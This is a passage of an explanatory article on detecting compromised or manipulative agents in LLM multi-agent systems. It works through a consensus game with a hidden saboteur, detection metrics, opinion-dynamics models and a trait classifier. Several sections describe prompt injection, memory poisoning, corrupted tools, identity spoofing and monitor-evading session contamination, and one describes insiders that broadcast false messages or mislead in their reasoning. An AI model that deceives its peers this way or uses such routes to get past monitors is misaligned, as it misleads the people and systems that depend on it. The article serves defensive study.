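# Identifying compromised or manipulative agents in multi-agent systems from behaviour and messages

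## What counts as a compromised agent, and what can an observer see?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages to reach a shared result. An agent is a program, usually driven by a large language model, that receives messages, decides what to do and acts. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software-security foundation, gives the example of a software operations team in which one agent plans deployments, another monitors performance, a third rolls back changes, and a coordinating agent hands out the work. They may all run on the same model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines a system as multi-agent when it has at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared storage, joint decisions or delegated tasks.

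That mutual influence is the reason for building such a system, but it also makes the system vulnerable, because a participant working against the rest sends its messages through the same channel as everyone else. Researchers who study this problem try to identify that participant from its moves, tool calls and messages, without inspecting the model that drives it.

### Four agents on a line

Most of the difficulty of identifying a compromised agent appears even in a very small game. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave several agents each a number between 0 and 100 and asked them to converge on the same number. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller range, let the agents talk, and added a saboteur.

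In their version, four agents start on random whole numbers from 0 to 20. Three are honest, meaning they pursue the group's stated goal of gathering at one point. The fourth is an insider whose hidden aim is to stop them. In every round, each agent sees its own position, the others' positions and the short messages the others broadcast in the previous round (there are none in the first round). It replies in a fixed format with three fields, labelled Reasoning, Message and Position. The other agents receive the message and the new position, but not the reasoning.

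Write $y_i^t$ for the position of agent $i$ in round $t$. The disagreement in that round is the largest gap between any two honest agents,

$$\Delta^t = \max_{i,j \text{ honest}} |y_i^t - y_j^t|,$$

and the group succeeds once this reaches zero. The insider's own position does not count. If the honest agents have not met after ten rounds, the run is a failure, and ending one step apart is as much a failure as ending fifteen apart.

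Sun and colleagues also gave each honest agent a behavioural attribute, a hidden tendency that shapes how it responds to others. When updating its position, a stubborn agent gives little weight to other agents' positions, a suggestible agent gives them a lot of weight, and a neutral agent balances them with its own.

Suppose that after three rounds, three agents stand at 10, 10 and 11. The fourth started at 19, has moved only to 18, and has just broadcast a false message: "Let's meet at 18, most of us are already close." An observer who doesn't know whether this run contains an insider has to decide whether this behaviour is evidence of one.

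### Four cases behind the word "bad"

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus a role, a memory and a set of tools. An attacker can compromise the agent by corrupting its role, memory or tools without changing the model.

Injected instructions are text that an attacker puts into the agent's input and the agent then treats as orders. The attacker may enter them directly or hide them in material the agent will read while working. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists retrieved documents and tool descriptions among the places they can be hidden. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak as a real case of hidden prompts making AI assistants leak data. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) distinguishes a subtler variety, goal hijacking,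 in which the planted instructions look like part of the assigned task and redirect the agent's final goal without taking over the whole agent. Goal hijacking can be hard for an observer to detect because much of what the agent does may still be ordinary work.

Poisoned memory can change an agent's behaviour long after the attack, so records that begin on the day of the bad act may not contain its cause. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines attacks in which the agent's code is sound and the attacker has no direct access to the memory store. The attacker sends harmless-looking emails containing hidden instructions, and the agent itself saves the content to memory. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes a document, picked up in a routine web search, that changes an agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later,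 with no detectable anomaly at either time.

A corrupted tool manipulates data or code that the agent relies on. *MalTool* (2026) describes tools that insert crafted records into an agent's memory, delete its files or bring an attacker's code into its workspace. The agent may reason correctly and still produce a bad result.

The insider in the line game differs because it had a hostile aim from the start, rather than being altered later. It uses the same interface as the honest agents and cannot edit their prompts, memories or outputs, but it can argue misleadingly, agree selectively, stay vague, and choose where to stand. Yang and colleagues call this a member adversary. They distinguish it from an outsider who controls content the system reads, a user who comes in through the authorised interface, and someone who controls shared infrastructure such as the message router. A hostile router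 is a particular problem for anyone who judges agents by their messages, since it can rewrite an honest agent's words in transit. The theory of distributed computing includes a more severe case, the Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. The insider in the line game has less freedom because it broadcasts every message.

A compromised agent is one that has been tampered with or planted. A manipulative agent steers others by misleading or covert means, whether or not anyone tampered with it. For example, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), a study of language models that had to agree on a colour, reports some messages that "could be considered manipulative", though its subject is incentives, not sabotage. A compromised agent can also do damage without manipulating anyone, for instance by deleting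 a file.

An honest agent can also do harm because another agent has misled it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes a compromised agent that writes instructions into its own output, which then manipulate the agent that receives it. Security engineers have long called the victim a "confused deputy". OWASP applies the term to an agent that has higher privileges than the user it serves and is tricked into misusing them. The log then records the harmful act under the deputy's name. How long such an agent still counts as honest is partly a matter of definition. It is honest if it pursues the group's goal on false information, but once the attacker's text is in its memory and directs what it does, calling it compromised seems right, even though its only mistake was to accept the message.

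Finally, an honest agent may be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' game, one agent mistakenly took 81 to be the next position of all the others and moved towards it, and the others gradually followed. To an observer, this looks much like successful manipulation, but there was no attacker. The security literature does not always distinguish such errors from manipulation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, but *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), describing the same OWASP category, includes an agent deleting production data because of a hallucination.

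Several explanations fit the agent at 18. It may have followed instructions hidden in its input to keep its position, or someone may have set it up to stall. It may have believed another agent's false claim about where the group was heading, or misread the numbers. It may also be honest but stubborn, and have said something careless.

### What the observer has to go on

In the line game, an outside observer can see each agent's messages and its decision trajectory, which is the sequence of positions it declares round by round. In larger systems, the observer can also see who talks to whom and what tool calls each agent makes, such as opening a file or sending an email. Tool calls are often better evidence than messages because a logged action does not depend on the agent's own account of it. For this reason, Microsoft recommends that requests for human approval summarise the underlying tool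 calls rather than the agent's description of them.

The observer usually can't see the system prompt (the standing instructions that tell an agent its role and aims) or the model's internal state. The insider's secret is in its prompt, so the observer has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Whoever runs the game can also log the Reasoning field, which the other agents never see. But this field may not reveal the secret, because one of the hostile prompts that Sun and colleagues wrote permits the agent to mislead in its reasoning as well as in its message.

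An observer can rely on a message's stated sender only if the system verifies who is writing. Microsoft describes compromised agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions to a coordinator that does not check these claims. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* mentions attackers who alter the metadata that monitoring dashboards treat as authoritative.

An observer's position also greatly affects what it can see. A monitor is a model or program that reads the agents' messages and actions and flags suspicious ones. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor placed beside one agent may have a detailed history of its neighbours but miss everything further away, while a central monitor may cover more of the system through less detailed logs. The period a monitor covers matters too. In what Microsoft calls session context contamination, an attacker introduces material early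 in a session that biases later steps, and no single step looks clearly abnormal. Catching this requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, and Microsoft's testers found that most systems did not do this.

Researchers differ in how much they look at. Of 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 used full execution traces, 20 used the messages or actions of individual agents, and four used only outcomes or final outputs. Methods that rely on full traces may be unusable in a system that keeps only its chat log.

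### Inferring, detecting, naming

With this evidence an observer can attempt three tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Inferring a trait means estimating a behavioural attribute of an agent, such as stubbornness, from its trajectory and messages. The estimate describes the agent but doesn't show that it is compromised, since honest agents can be stubborn too.

Detection means deciding whether something in the run is wrong. In the line game, a crude detector could raise an alarm whenever ten rounds pass without a meeting. It would flag some sabotage, but also every run in which honest agents failed by themselves, and it would not identify who was to blame.

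Naming the agent responsible is the hardest of these. Wang and colleagues treat it as inferring, from every agent's outputs in every round, which set of agents is most likely to be the set under attack. In their formulation, an attack may begin with a small set of agents whose messages then corrupt others, so the attacked set can only grow, $V^{(0)} \subseteq V^{(1)} \subseteq \dots \subseteq V^{(t)}$. An observer who starts watching late may correctly name several corrupted agents but miss the one that started the attack.

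Yang and colleagues add that tracing the path of a harm does not establish its cause. They propose replaying the run under controlled conditions, or removing a component and checking whether the harm persists. In the line example, an observer could restart from round three many times with a neutral agent in place of the one at 18. If the other three then meet much more often, the suspicion gains real support. That result still would not show intent, because removing an honest but stubborn agent might have the same effect.

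Automated detectors come in two main types. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled honest or compromised. It can pick up subtle differences between the two, but it may fail on an attack unlike those in its examples. An anomaly detector learns what normal interaction looks like and scores departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, but it can give a high score to an honest agent that behaves unusually and a low score to a compromised agent that behaves normally. Published descriptions do not always use the terms this way. Wang and colleagues present G-Safeguard's task as anomaly detection, but they train it on agents labelled as attacked or not, which makes it a supervised detector.

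### Counting right and wrong accusations

Suppose we run the line game fifty times with four agents each time. Twenty runs have one insider and the other thirty have none, so 20 of the 200 agents are bad. A detector flags 34 agents, with the following (invented) results.

| | Insiders | Honest agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

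The base rate is the share of all agents that are bad, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Recall is the share of bad agents that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest agents that it flags, here 18 of 180, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged agents that are bad, here 16 of 34, or 47%. More than half of the flagged agents are therefore honest, even though the detector clears 90% of honest agents. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one group, but precision is calculated across both, so it also depends on how common bad agents are.

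The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.47 \cdot 0.80}{0.47 + 0.80} \approx 0.59.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flags everybody therefore gets a low F1 when insiders are rare. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a detector that catches no insiders. It is 89% here, and a detector that never flagged anyone would reach 90%.

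Many detectors give each agent a score and flag those above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off flags fewer honest agents but misses more insiders, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same cut-off. Both rates can also be calculated per message or per run, and the choice matters because a detector that wrongly flags one message in a hundred will eventually flag an honest agent that sends hundreds of them.

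The figures in the table also depend on which agents the evaluator counts as bad. Suppose four of the 18 wrongly flagged agents were honest ones that an insider had misled, and the evaluator counts them as attacked, following Wang and colleagues' growing set of attacked agents. There are then 24 bad agents, and the detector has caught 20 of them. Precision rises from 47% to 59% and recall from 80% to 83%, though the detector has flagged the same agents as before.

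## How are stubbornness and suggestibility inferred?

An observer can start with the moves alone. Suppose an agent in the line game stands at 4 while its three peers average 14. A stubborn agent will stay near 4 and a suggestible one will go most of the way to 14, so the share of the distance it covers measures the weight it gives to others:

$$w = \frac{\text{new position} - \text{old position}}{\text{others' mean} - \text{old position}}$$

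The others' mean excludes the agent's own value. A move to 5 gives $w = (5-4)/(14-4) = 0.1$, a move to 9 gives 0.5, and a move to 13 gives 0.9.

Psychologists call the same ratio the weight of advice. In their experiments, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards advisers who sounded competent. So $w$ depends on the adviser as well as the person. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces low weights to two causes, confidence in one's own first judgement and lack of trust in the advice. The ratio alone doesn't show which cause applies, so an agent that barely moves may be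 stubborn, or it may have good reason to distrust these particular peers.

The ratio also breaks down when the agent is already at the others' mean. The denominator is then zero and $w$ is undefined, because staying put and following the group are the same act. For this reason, *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared advice-taking in patients with schizophrenia and in a control group, dropped the 2.33% of answers that were identical to the advice.

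When an agent is close to the others' mean, $w$ is defined but unreliable. Positions in the line game are whole numbers, so agents must round their intended positions. Rounding changes $w$ by at most 0.05 if the agent is 10 steps from the mean, but by up to 0.5 if it is one step away. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns of this instability and adds that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

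Sensible moves can also produce values outside that range. In the run where three agents stand at 10, 10 and 11 and the fourth holds out at 18, suppose the agent at 11 moves to 10 to join its two neighbours. The mean of the others is 12.67, so its $w$ is −0.6, as if it were moving away from the group. An agent that waits at 10 for its neighbour to arrive gets a $w$ of 0, the same as a completely stubborn agent. The agent at 18 distorts everyone else's measurement by its position alone. Using the median instead of the mean corrects the score of the agent at 11 to 1, but the waiting agent still scores 0.

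Averaging $w$ over many moves can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that an average of 0.3 might come from a person who always moves 30% of the way, or from one who ignores the advice 70% of the time and fully adopts it the other 30%. They recommend plotting each shift against the distance to the advice. The points fall on one line with slope $w$ if the person averages, and on two lines if the person switches between ignoring and adopting the advice. Fitting a line through the origin also helps with the small denominators, since points near the origin hardly affect its slope. But the method needs many moves per individual, which is why Love and colleagues gave their 89 participants a long series of simple judgements about coloured pixels.

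When agents choose among categories, stubbornness and suggestibility can't be measured by how far an agent moves towards others' positions, and an agent can be high in both. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) fits one parameter for a model's inertia (its tendency to repeat its own last verdict) and others for its conformity to verdicts it has seen. The GPT model had the highest inertia, with an odds ratio of 8.31 for repeating itself, against 4.39 for Claude and 2.76 for Gemini. It was also the most conformist within a round, with an odds ratio of 9.20, while Claude's was 1.03, which means almost no conformity. A single scale from stubborn to suggestible could not show that the GPT model was high in both. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* counts how often an agent picks a different colour from most of its neighbours. This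 count rose for some models and fell for others once they could talk.

### Attachment to the present position or to the first one

The ratio $w$ describes one move. To describe a whole run, researchers borrow equations from the study of human opinion. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next position is a weighted average of everybody's current positions, including its own:

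$$y_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j^t, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

The entry $W_{ii}$ is the agent's trust in itself. If the agent weights its peers equally, then $w = 1 - W_{ii}$. Under fairly mild conditions, agents that follow this rule all reach the same position.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards the place where the agent began:

$$y_i^{t+1} = s_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j^t + (1 - s_i)\, y_i^0.$$

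Here $s_i$ is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At $s_i = 1$ the rule reduces to DeGroot's. Below 1, the agent always gives some weight to its initial opinion, and the group usually doesn't reach full consensus.

An agent can therefore hold back for two reasons. It may give weight to its current position, which slows it down, or to its starting position, which stops it from ever reaching the position it is being drawn toward. An observer can infer only the sum of the two weights from the first move, because the current and starting positions are then the same. Once the agent has moved, the positions differ, and each further move gives an equation in which the two weights appear separately.

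Suppose the peers stay at 14 and the agent starts at 4. One version of the agent splits its weight equally between the peers and its current position, and another splits it equally between the peers and its starting position.

| Round | Attached to current position | Attached to starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 12.75 | 9 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 9 |

Both agents score $w = 0.5$ on their first move. After that, the agent in the left column keeps scoring 0.5, while the one in the right column scores 0. An observer who looked only at $w$ might conclude that the right-hand agent became stubborn after round 1, although it followed the same rule throughout.

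Observers often lack the evidence to make this distinction in the cases where they would most like to make it. If an agent never leaves its starting position, an observer can't separate the two attachments, however long they watch. Agents that agree quickly also stop producing evidence. In Sun and colleagues' runs without an insider, the game lasted only 4.32 rounds on average.

The equations can be fitted to longer conversations. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of the same model discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds, each starting with a different stance. A sentiment classifier turned every message into a number, and the experimenters chose the weights that minimised the squared prediction error. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large.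 Multiplying out the averages for GPT-4o mini gives roughly 0.60 of the weight to peers, 0.22 to the agent's current opinion and 0.18 to its first one. The first move alone would have shown only the split between 0.60 for peers and 0.40 for the agent's own opinion, because its current and first opinions are the same at that point.

That fit has five unknowns for each agent (four free weights and a susceptibility) and 19 transitions to estimate them from. The four-agent line game has four unknowns per agent and perhaps four moves, so an observer has to simplify, for instance by assuming that an agent weights all its peers equally. Some of the attachment to initial opinions that He and colleagues measured may come from their prompts, which kept those opinions in view when testing the Friedkin–Johnsen model and left them out when testing DeGroot's.

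In other experiments, agents showed very little attachment to their starting position. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, ran groups of 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The fitted weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion shared by all the agents helped much more, cutting the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. This shared opinion varied with the model and the topic, and Probine and colleagues caution that the added term may also capture effects of the prompts and of how they measured opinions.

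If the underlying model leans towards one side of a question, an agent will look suggestible when its peers argue for that side and stubborn when they argue against it. An observer would then mistake the model's bias for a trait of the agent. The model is probably less biased about a number on a line than about vaccines, but an agent could still favour round numbers or the midpoint.

Probine and colleagues also found self-weights between 0.60 and 0.70 in every setting, and explain that these values depend on the time step they chose. Sampling the same conversation twice as often makes each agent appear to change less per step. Self-weights from two experiments are therefore comparable only if a "round" means the same thing in both.

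Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, give every agent its own fixed pull. Three agents in a ring diagnosed a disease from symptoms and revised their probabilities over five rounds. Under both classical models an opinion can never leave the range of the opinions the group started with. In many runs, however, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value that any agent had held at the outset. Pokharel and Dantu explain this by a hidden anchor $b_i$, a belief that the agent never states but keeps moving towards:

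$$y_i^{t+1} = y_i^t + \alpha \sum_{j \in N_i} (y_j^t - y_i^t) + \beta_i\,(b_i - y_i^t).$$

$N_i$ is the set of peers the agent can see, $\alpha$ is the strength of their pull, and $\beta_i$ is the strength of the anchor's pull. Fitting the equation gives $\beta_i$ and the product $\beta_i b_i$, and dividing the product by $\beta_i$ gives the anchor $b_i$. When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the division magnifies small errors so much that the recovered anchor is meaningless.

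The anchor model fitted the observed runs best for all three language models tested, but it was bound to because it has more free parameters than its rivals. A better test is to predict an unseen run using parameters fitted to other runs. On unseen runs, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 5% for the classical models. For Qwen3-32B it explained 8%, slightly less than its rivals. For gpt-oss-20b it did worse than predicting the average change every time. The Llama agents therefore seem to have a hidden anchor, but there is no good evidence that the gpt-oss agents do.

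*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports a similar check for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with weights fitted on the early rounds of ten-round deliberations and tested on the later ones. The model predicted much of the later change in agents' opinions, though the fit also suggested that agents' behaviour shifts somewhat during a deliberation.

These results conflict on which pull matters, which is unsurprising given how much the models, topics and prompts differ. An observer should probably treat each equation as a candidate and keep the one that best predicts rounds not used to fit it.

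None of these experiments can check a fitted weight against the true one, which is unknown. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and setting each agent's stubbornness by hand. When an agent speaks, a language model turns its belief into text. A second call to the model converts the text back into a number, and each listener's belief moves part of the way towards that number. On the first message it hears, an agent moves two thirds of the way if its stubbornness parameter is 0.5, and 3% of the way if it is 32.

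Akbar and colleagues then tried to estimate the parameter from how beliefs changed. Their estimates put the seven settings in the right order for all four language models they tested, but tended to be low, with a setting of 32 estimated at 25 to 30. They discarded every exchange in which speaker and listener already nearly agreed, for the same reason that $w$ fails near the mean. In a variant where the population drifted into agreement, the share of usable exchanges fell from 76% to 12% and the relative error in the estimated stubbornness nearly tripled.

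This is encouraging because it means a belief can pass through language without destroying the signal. But the experimenters had a log of every agent's actual belief and used agents built to follow the fitted equation, while an outside observer of ordinary agents has neither advantage.

### From moves to types

An observer who wants a verdict such as "stubborn" rather than a number can compare how well each type explains the moves. Let a small move be one with $w$ below 0.2, and suppose that stubborn agents make small moves 80% of the time, neutral agents 30% and suggestible agents 10%. (These figures are invented.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief in each type by the probability of the observed move under that type, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

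$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{move}) = \frac{P(\text{move} \mid \text{type})\,P(\text{type})}{\sum_{k} P(\text{move} \mid k)\,P(k)}.$$

If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of "stubborn" is $0.8/(0.8+0.3+0.1) = 0.67$ after one small move and $0.64/(0.64+0.09+0.01) = 0.86$ after a second.

| Type | Chance of a small move | Belief at the start | After one small move | After two |
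|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Suggestible | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the agent then makes a large move, belief in "stubborn" falls back to 0.64.

With so few moves, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. If only one agent in ten is stubborn, one in ten is suggestible and the rest are neutral, the same two small moves raise the belief in "stubborn" to just 0.47. The calculation also treats the two moves as independent given the agent's type. If the agent misread the same instruction in both rounds, the second small move should raise the belief much less than it does in the calculation.

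This way of reasoning is much older than language-model agents. Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls it type-based reasoning and compares it with methods that reconstruct an agent's decision rule from scratch and methods that train a classifier. Type-based reasoning adapts quickly because the observer starts with a short list of known types and needs to see only a few actions to choose among them. A type can be a black box, as long as it assigns probabilities to actions. Reconstruction and classification are more flexible but usually need more data, and a trained classifier can be difficult to update in the middle of an interaction.

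The main weakness in Albrecht and Stone's account is that an observer cannot tell from its beliefs that the list of types is wrong. Suppose an agent suddenly moves away from everybody, which a stubborn agent would do 2% of the time and the other two types 1% of the time. Bayes' rule turns equal starting beliefs into 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which looks like moderate support for "stubborn" even though the move was very unlikely for every type on the list. The warning sign is the low denominator of Bayes' rule, here about 0.013, which an observer omits if it reports only the final beliefs.

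Alternatively, a network can learn its own description of an agent. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet from three networks trained together. The character net compresses an agent's past episodes into a vector. The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction net combines the vectors to forecast the agent's next action and which objects it will pick up. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), ToMnet worked on several kinds of simulated agent, which moved around collecting coloured squares, and generalised well to a kind it had never seen.

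ToMnet doesn't need a fixed list of types, so it avoids forcing a new kind of agent into an old category. But its vectors are unlabelled. To use one as evidence of stubbornness, someone has to find out which vectors belong to stubborn agents, which requires agents whose stubbornness is already known.

### Agents prompted to have a personality

The easy way to make a language-model agent stubborn or suggestible is to write the trait into its prompt. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

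Before any personalities were assigned, most agents moved to the average of all positions, usually including their own. When agents include their own position, $w$ rises with group size. If an agent at 4 has three peers who average 14, the average of all four is 11.5, and moving there gives $w = 0.75$. The same strategy gives 0.5 in a group of two and 0.9 in a group of ten. A cut-off for "suggestible" that works in a pair would therefore mislabel ordinary cooperative agents in a larger group.

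Some agents behaved stubbornly or suggestibly without being instructed to. The stubborn ones kept their positions and expected the others to move towards them. The suggestible ones adopted another agent's exact position. The value of $w$ can be misleading in these cases because it measures movement towards the peers' mean. For example, if an agent at 4 has peers at 1, 20 and 21, copying the peer at 21 gives $w = 1.7$ and copying the peer at 1 gives $w = -0.3$.

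Chen and colleagues then assigned the two personalities by prompt. When they paired a stubborn agent with a suggestible one, the suggestible agent gradually moved to the other's position, while the stubborn agent hardly moved. Two stubborn agents each waited for the other to give way, and agreed slowly if at all. Two suggestible agents could swap positions round after round. Groups of ten suggestible agents often agreed because they tended to move toward the majority. Several stubborn agents in a group of ten could split it into separate clusters.

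These experiments showed that a line in a prompt can produce recognisably different trajectories. They also gave later researchers an easy way to get labelled examples, because whoever writes the prompt knows the agent's trait.

### A classifier that reads moves and messages

Sun and colleagues used such labels to train a classifier, which they built for an attacker's use but which any observer with the same log could run. It takes the history of one honest agent and returns one of three types, stubborn, suggestible or neutral:

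$$\hat{c}_j = g(Y_j, M_j).$$

Here $Y_j$ lists the positions agent $j$ has taken so far, $M_j$ lists the messages it has sent, and $\hat{c}_j$ is the classifier's guess at its type. The guess is correct if it matches the personality prompt the agent received.

The classifier handles the positions in two ways. It first looks up an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts, for each position and another for each change of position. It joins the two at each step and feeds the result to a gated recurrent unit, a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. This part can learn patterns such as a large jump followed by several small corrections.

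Alongside it, a second small network receives summary features that Sun and colleagues chose by hand. These include the first and last positions, the net and total movement, the average and largest step, the number of different positions visited, the number of direction changes, and the length of the trajectory.

The classifier converts the agent's messages into vectors using BERT, an older language model. It reads up to ten messages, cuts each off after 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and takes one vector per message. Sun and colleagues froze BERT, meaning that training did not alter it, so the classifier used BERT's existing general-purpose vectors. Another recurrent unit reads the vectors in order and summarises the agent's side of the conversation.

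Finally, the classifier joins the three summaries and passes them through a layer of 128 units to three outputs, one probability for each type. Training minimises a weighted loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} r(c_j)\, \log P(c_j \mid Y_j, M_j).$$

The sum runs over the $n$ training examples, $c_j$ is the agent's true type, and $r(c_j)$ is a weight that depends on how common that type is in the data. The penalty is large when the classifier gives the true type a low probability. The weights keep the classifier from reducing its penalty by favouring the most common type.

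Sun and colleagues report that this classifier identified agents' types with 100% accuracy. This is strikingly high for such short histories, and there are several reasons not to treat it as a measure of how well behaviour reveals stubbornness.

Most importantly, the prompts told the agents how to sound as well as how to act. The stubborn prompt described the agent as an "EXTREMELY STUBBORN person" and told it to "naturally sound reluctant to move too far" in its messages. The other prompts told suggestible agents to sound willing to follow others, and neutral agents to sound cooperative and focused on agreement. Each message therefore contained something close to the label itself. BERT can separate a message like "I'd rather stay near 4" from one like "Happy to come to you" by wording alone, without modelling group dynamics.

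The positions, by contrast, seem to be fairly weak evidence in this design. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the classifier receives the agent's own positions but not those of its peers, so it cannot calculate $w$. An agent that moves from 10 to 11 has covered half the distance if its peers average 12 and a tenth if they average 20, yet the position inputs are identical. A message may mention the peers' positions, but then the evidence again comes from the message.

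Moves also varied considerably within each type. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network to predict honest agents' next positions, with their true types supplied, and it predicted the exact position only 53% to 62% of the time. Stubborn agents still compromised despite the extreme wording of their prompt. Groups of three stubborn agents and one neutral agent, with no insider, reached agreement in 90% of 50 runs. Types can overlap on any one move and still be distinguishable over many, so perfect classification from moves remains possible, but these results make it seem unlikely from a handful of moves.

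Retraining the classifier on moves alone and on messages alone, a test called an ablation, would show how much each contributes to its performance. Sun and colleagues report no such test, and they don't say how many agents the 100% result is based on. That number matters because with no errors among 30 independent cases, the true error rate could still be about 10%, while with no errors among 1,500 it would very probably be below 0.2%.

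It is also unclear how much data the classifier had. Sun and colleagues write in one place that types are inferred from "one initial interaction round", and in another that the accuracy comes from the "first episode", which can last up to ten rounds. A single round provides one move and one message, written before the agent has read anything from its peers, so there are no changes of direction to count and no way to distinguish attachment to the current position from attachment to the first. If the classifier was perfect after one round, the wording of that message almost certainly explains it. If it had a full episode, the pattern of movement could have contributed more.

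Sun and colleagues never used the classifier to label an insider, so even a perfect score would apply only to honest agents. Its three outputs must sum to one, so given an insider's history, it would have to label the insider stubborn, suggestible or neutral, just as Bayes' rule did with the agent that moved away from everybody. Whether any of those labels helps identify compromised agents and whether an agent keeps its type from one task to the next are separate questions.

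A harder version of the experiment would only require changing the prompts. They could specify only how the agents move, not how they write their messages, and some stubborn agents could be instructed to sound accommodating while staying where they are. If the classifier remained accurate after the second change, it would have learned something about how agents respond to one another. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the original 100% measured how faithfully GPT-4o follows an instruction about tone.

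## Does stubbornness or suggestibility reveal a compromised agent?

Suppose the classifier is as good as its score, and it labels the agent at 18 stubborn. The label supports an accusation only if saboteurs are stubborn more often than honest agents, and if it describes the agent itself, not just the situation the agent was in.

### Moves that fit two explanations

Bayes' rule can weigh an insider against an honest agent just as it weighed one type against another. It is easiest to read in terms of odds:

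$$\frac{P(\text{insider} \mid \text{moves})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{moves})} = \frac{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{insider})}{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{insider})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suspicion rises if it is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose a saboteur who has decided to stay put makes a small move in 80% of rounds, and so does a stubborn honest agent. If these are the only two explanations the observer considers, the likelihood ratio of a small move is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so a 10% suspicion that the agent is a saboteur stays at 10%. Ten more small moves would also leave it at 10%, though they would make the observer surer that the agent is stubborn.

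Most groups also contain honest agents that aren't stubborn, so stubbornness is some evidence of compromise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of honest agents are stubborn and the rest make small moves in 30% of rounds. A randomly chosen honest agent then makes a small move with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Small moves in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an insider |
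|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 35% |
| No limit | 5.0 | 36% |

Suspicion levels off because further small moves only rule out flexible honest agents. Once only insiders and stubborn honest agents remain, more small moves fit both equally well. In this example, the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of honest agents that are stubborn, or 1/0.2 = 5.

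Even that ceiling assumes that every insider keeps its position. The insider in Sun and colleagues' game could instead go along with the group and do its damage through misleading messages. If half of all insiders changed position as flexible honest agents do, the ceiling would fall to 2.5, and those insiders would look slightly safer than average.

An observer can still use other evidence to distinguish the two explanations. The agent at 18 falsely claimed that most of the group was already close to its position, which an honest agent that could see the positions would rarely do. But the observer learns this by checking the message against the log, not from the agent's stubbornness.

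### Honest reasons for not moving

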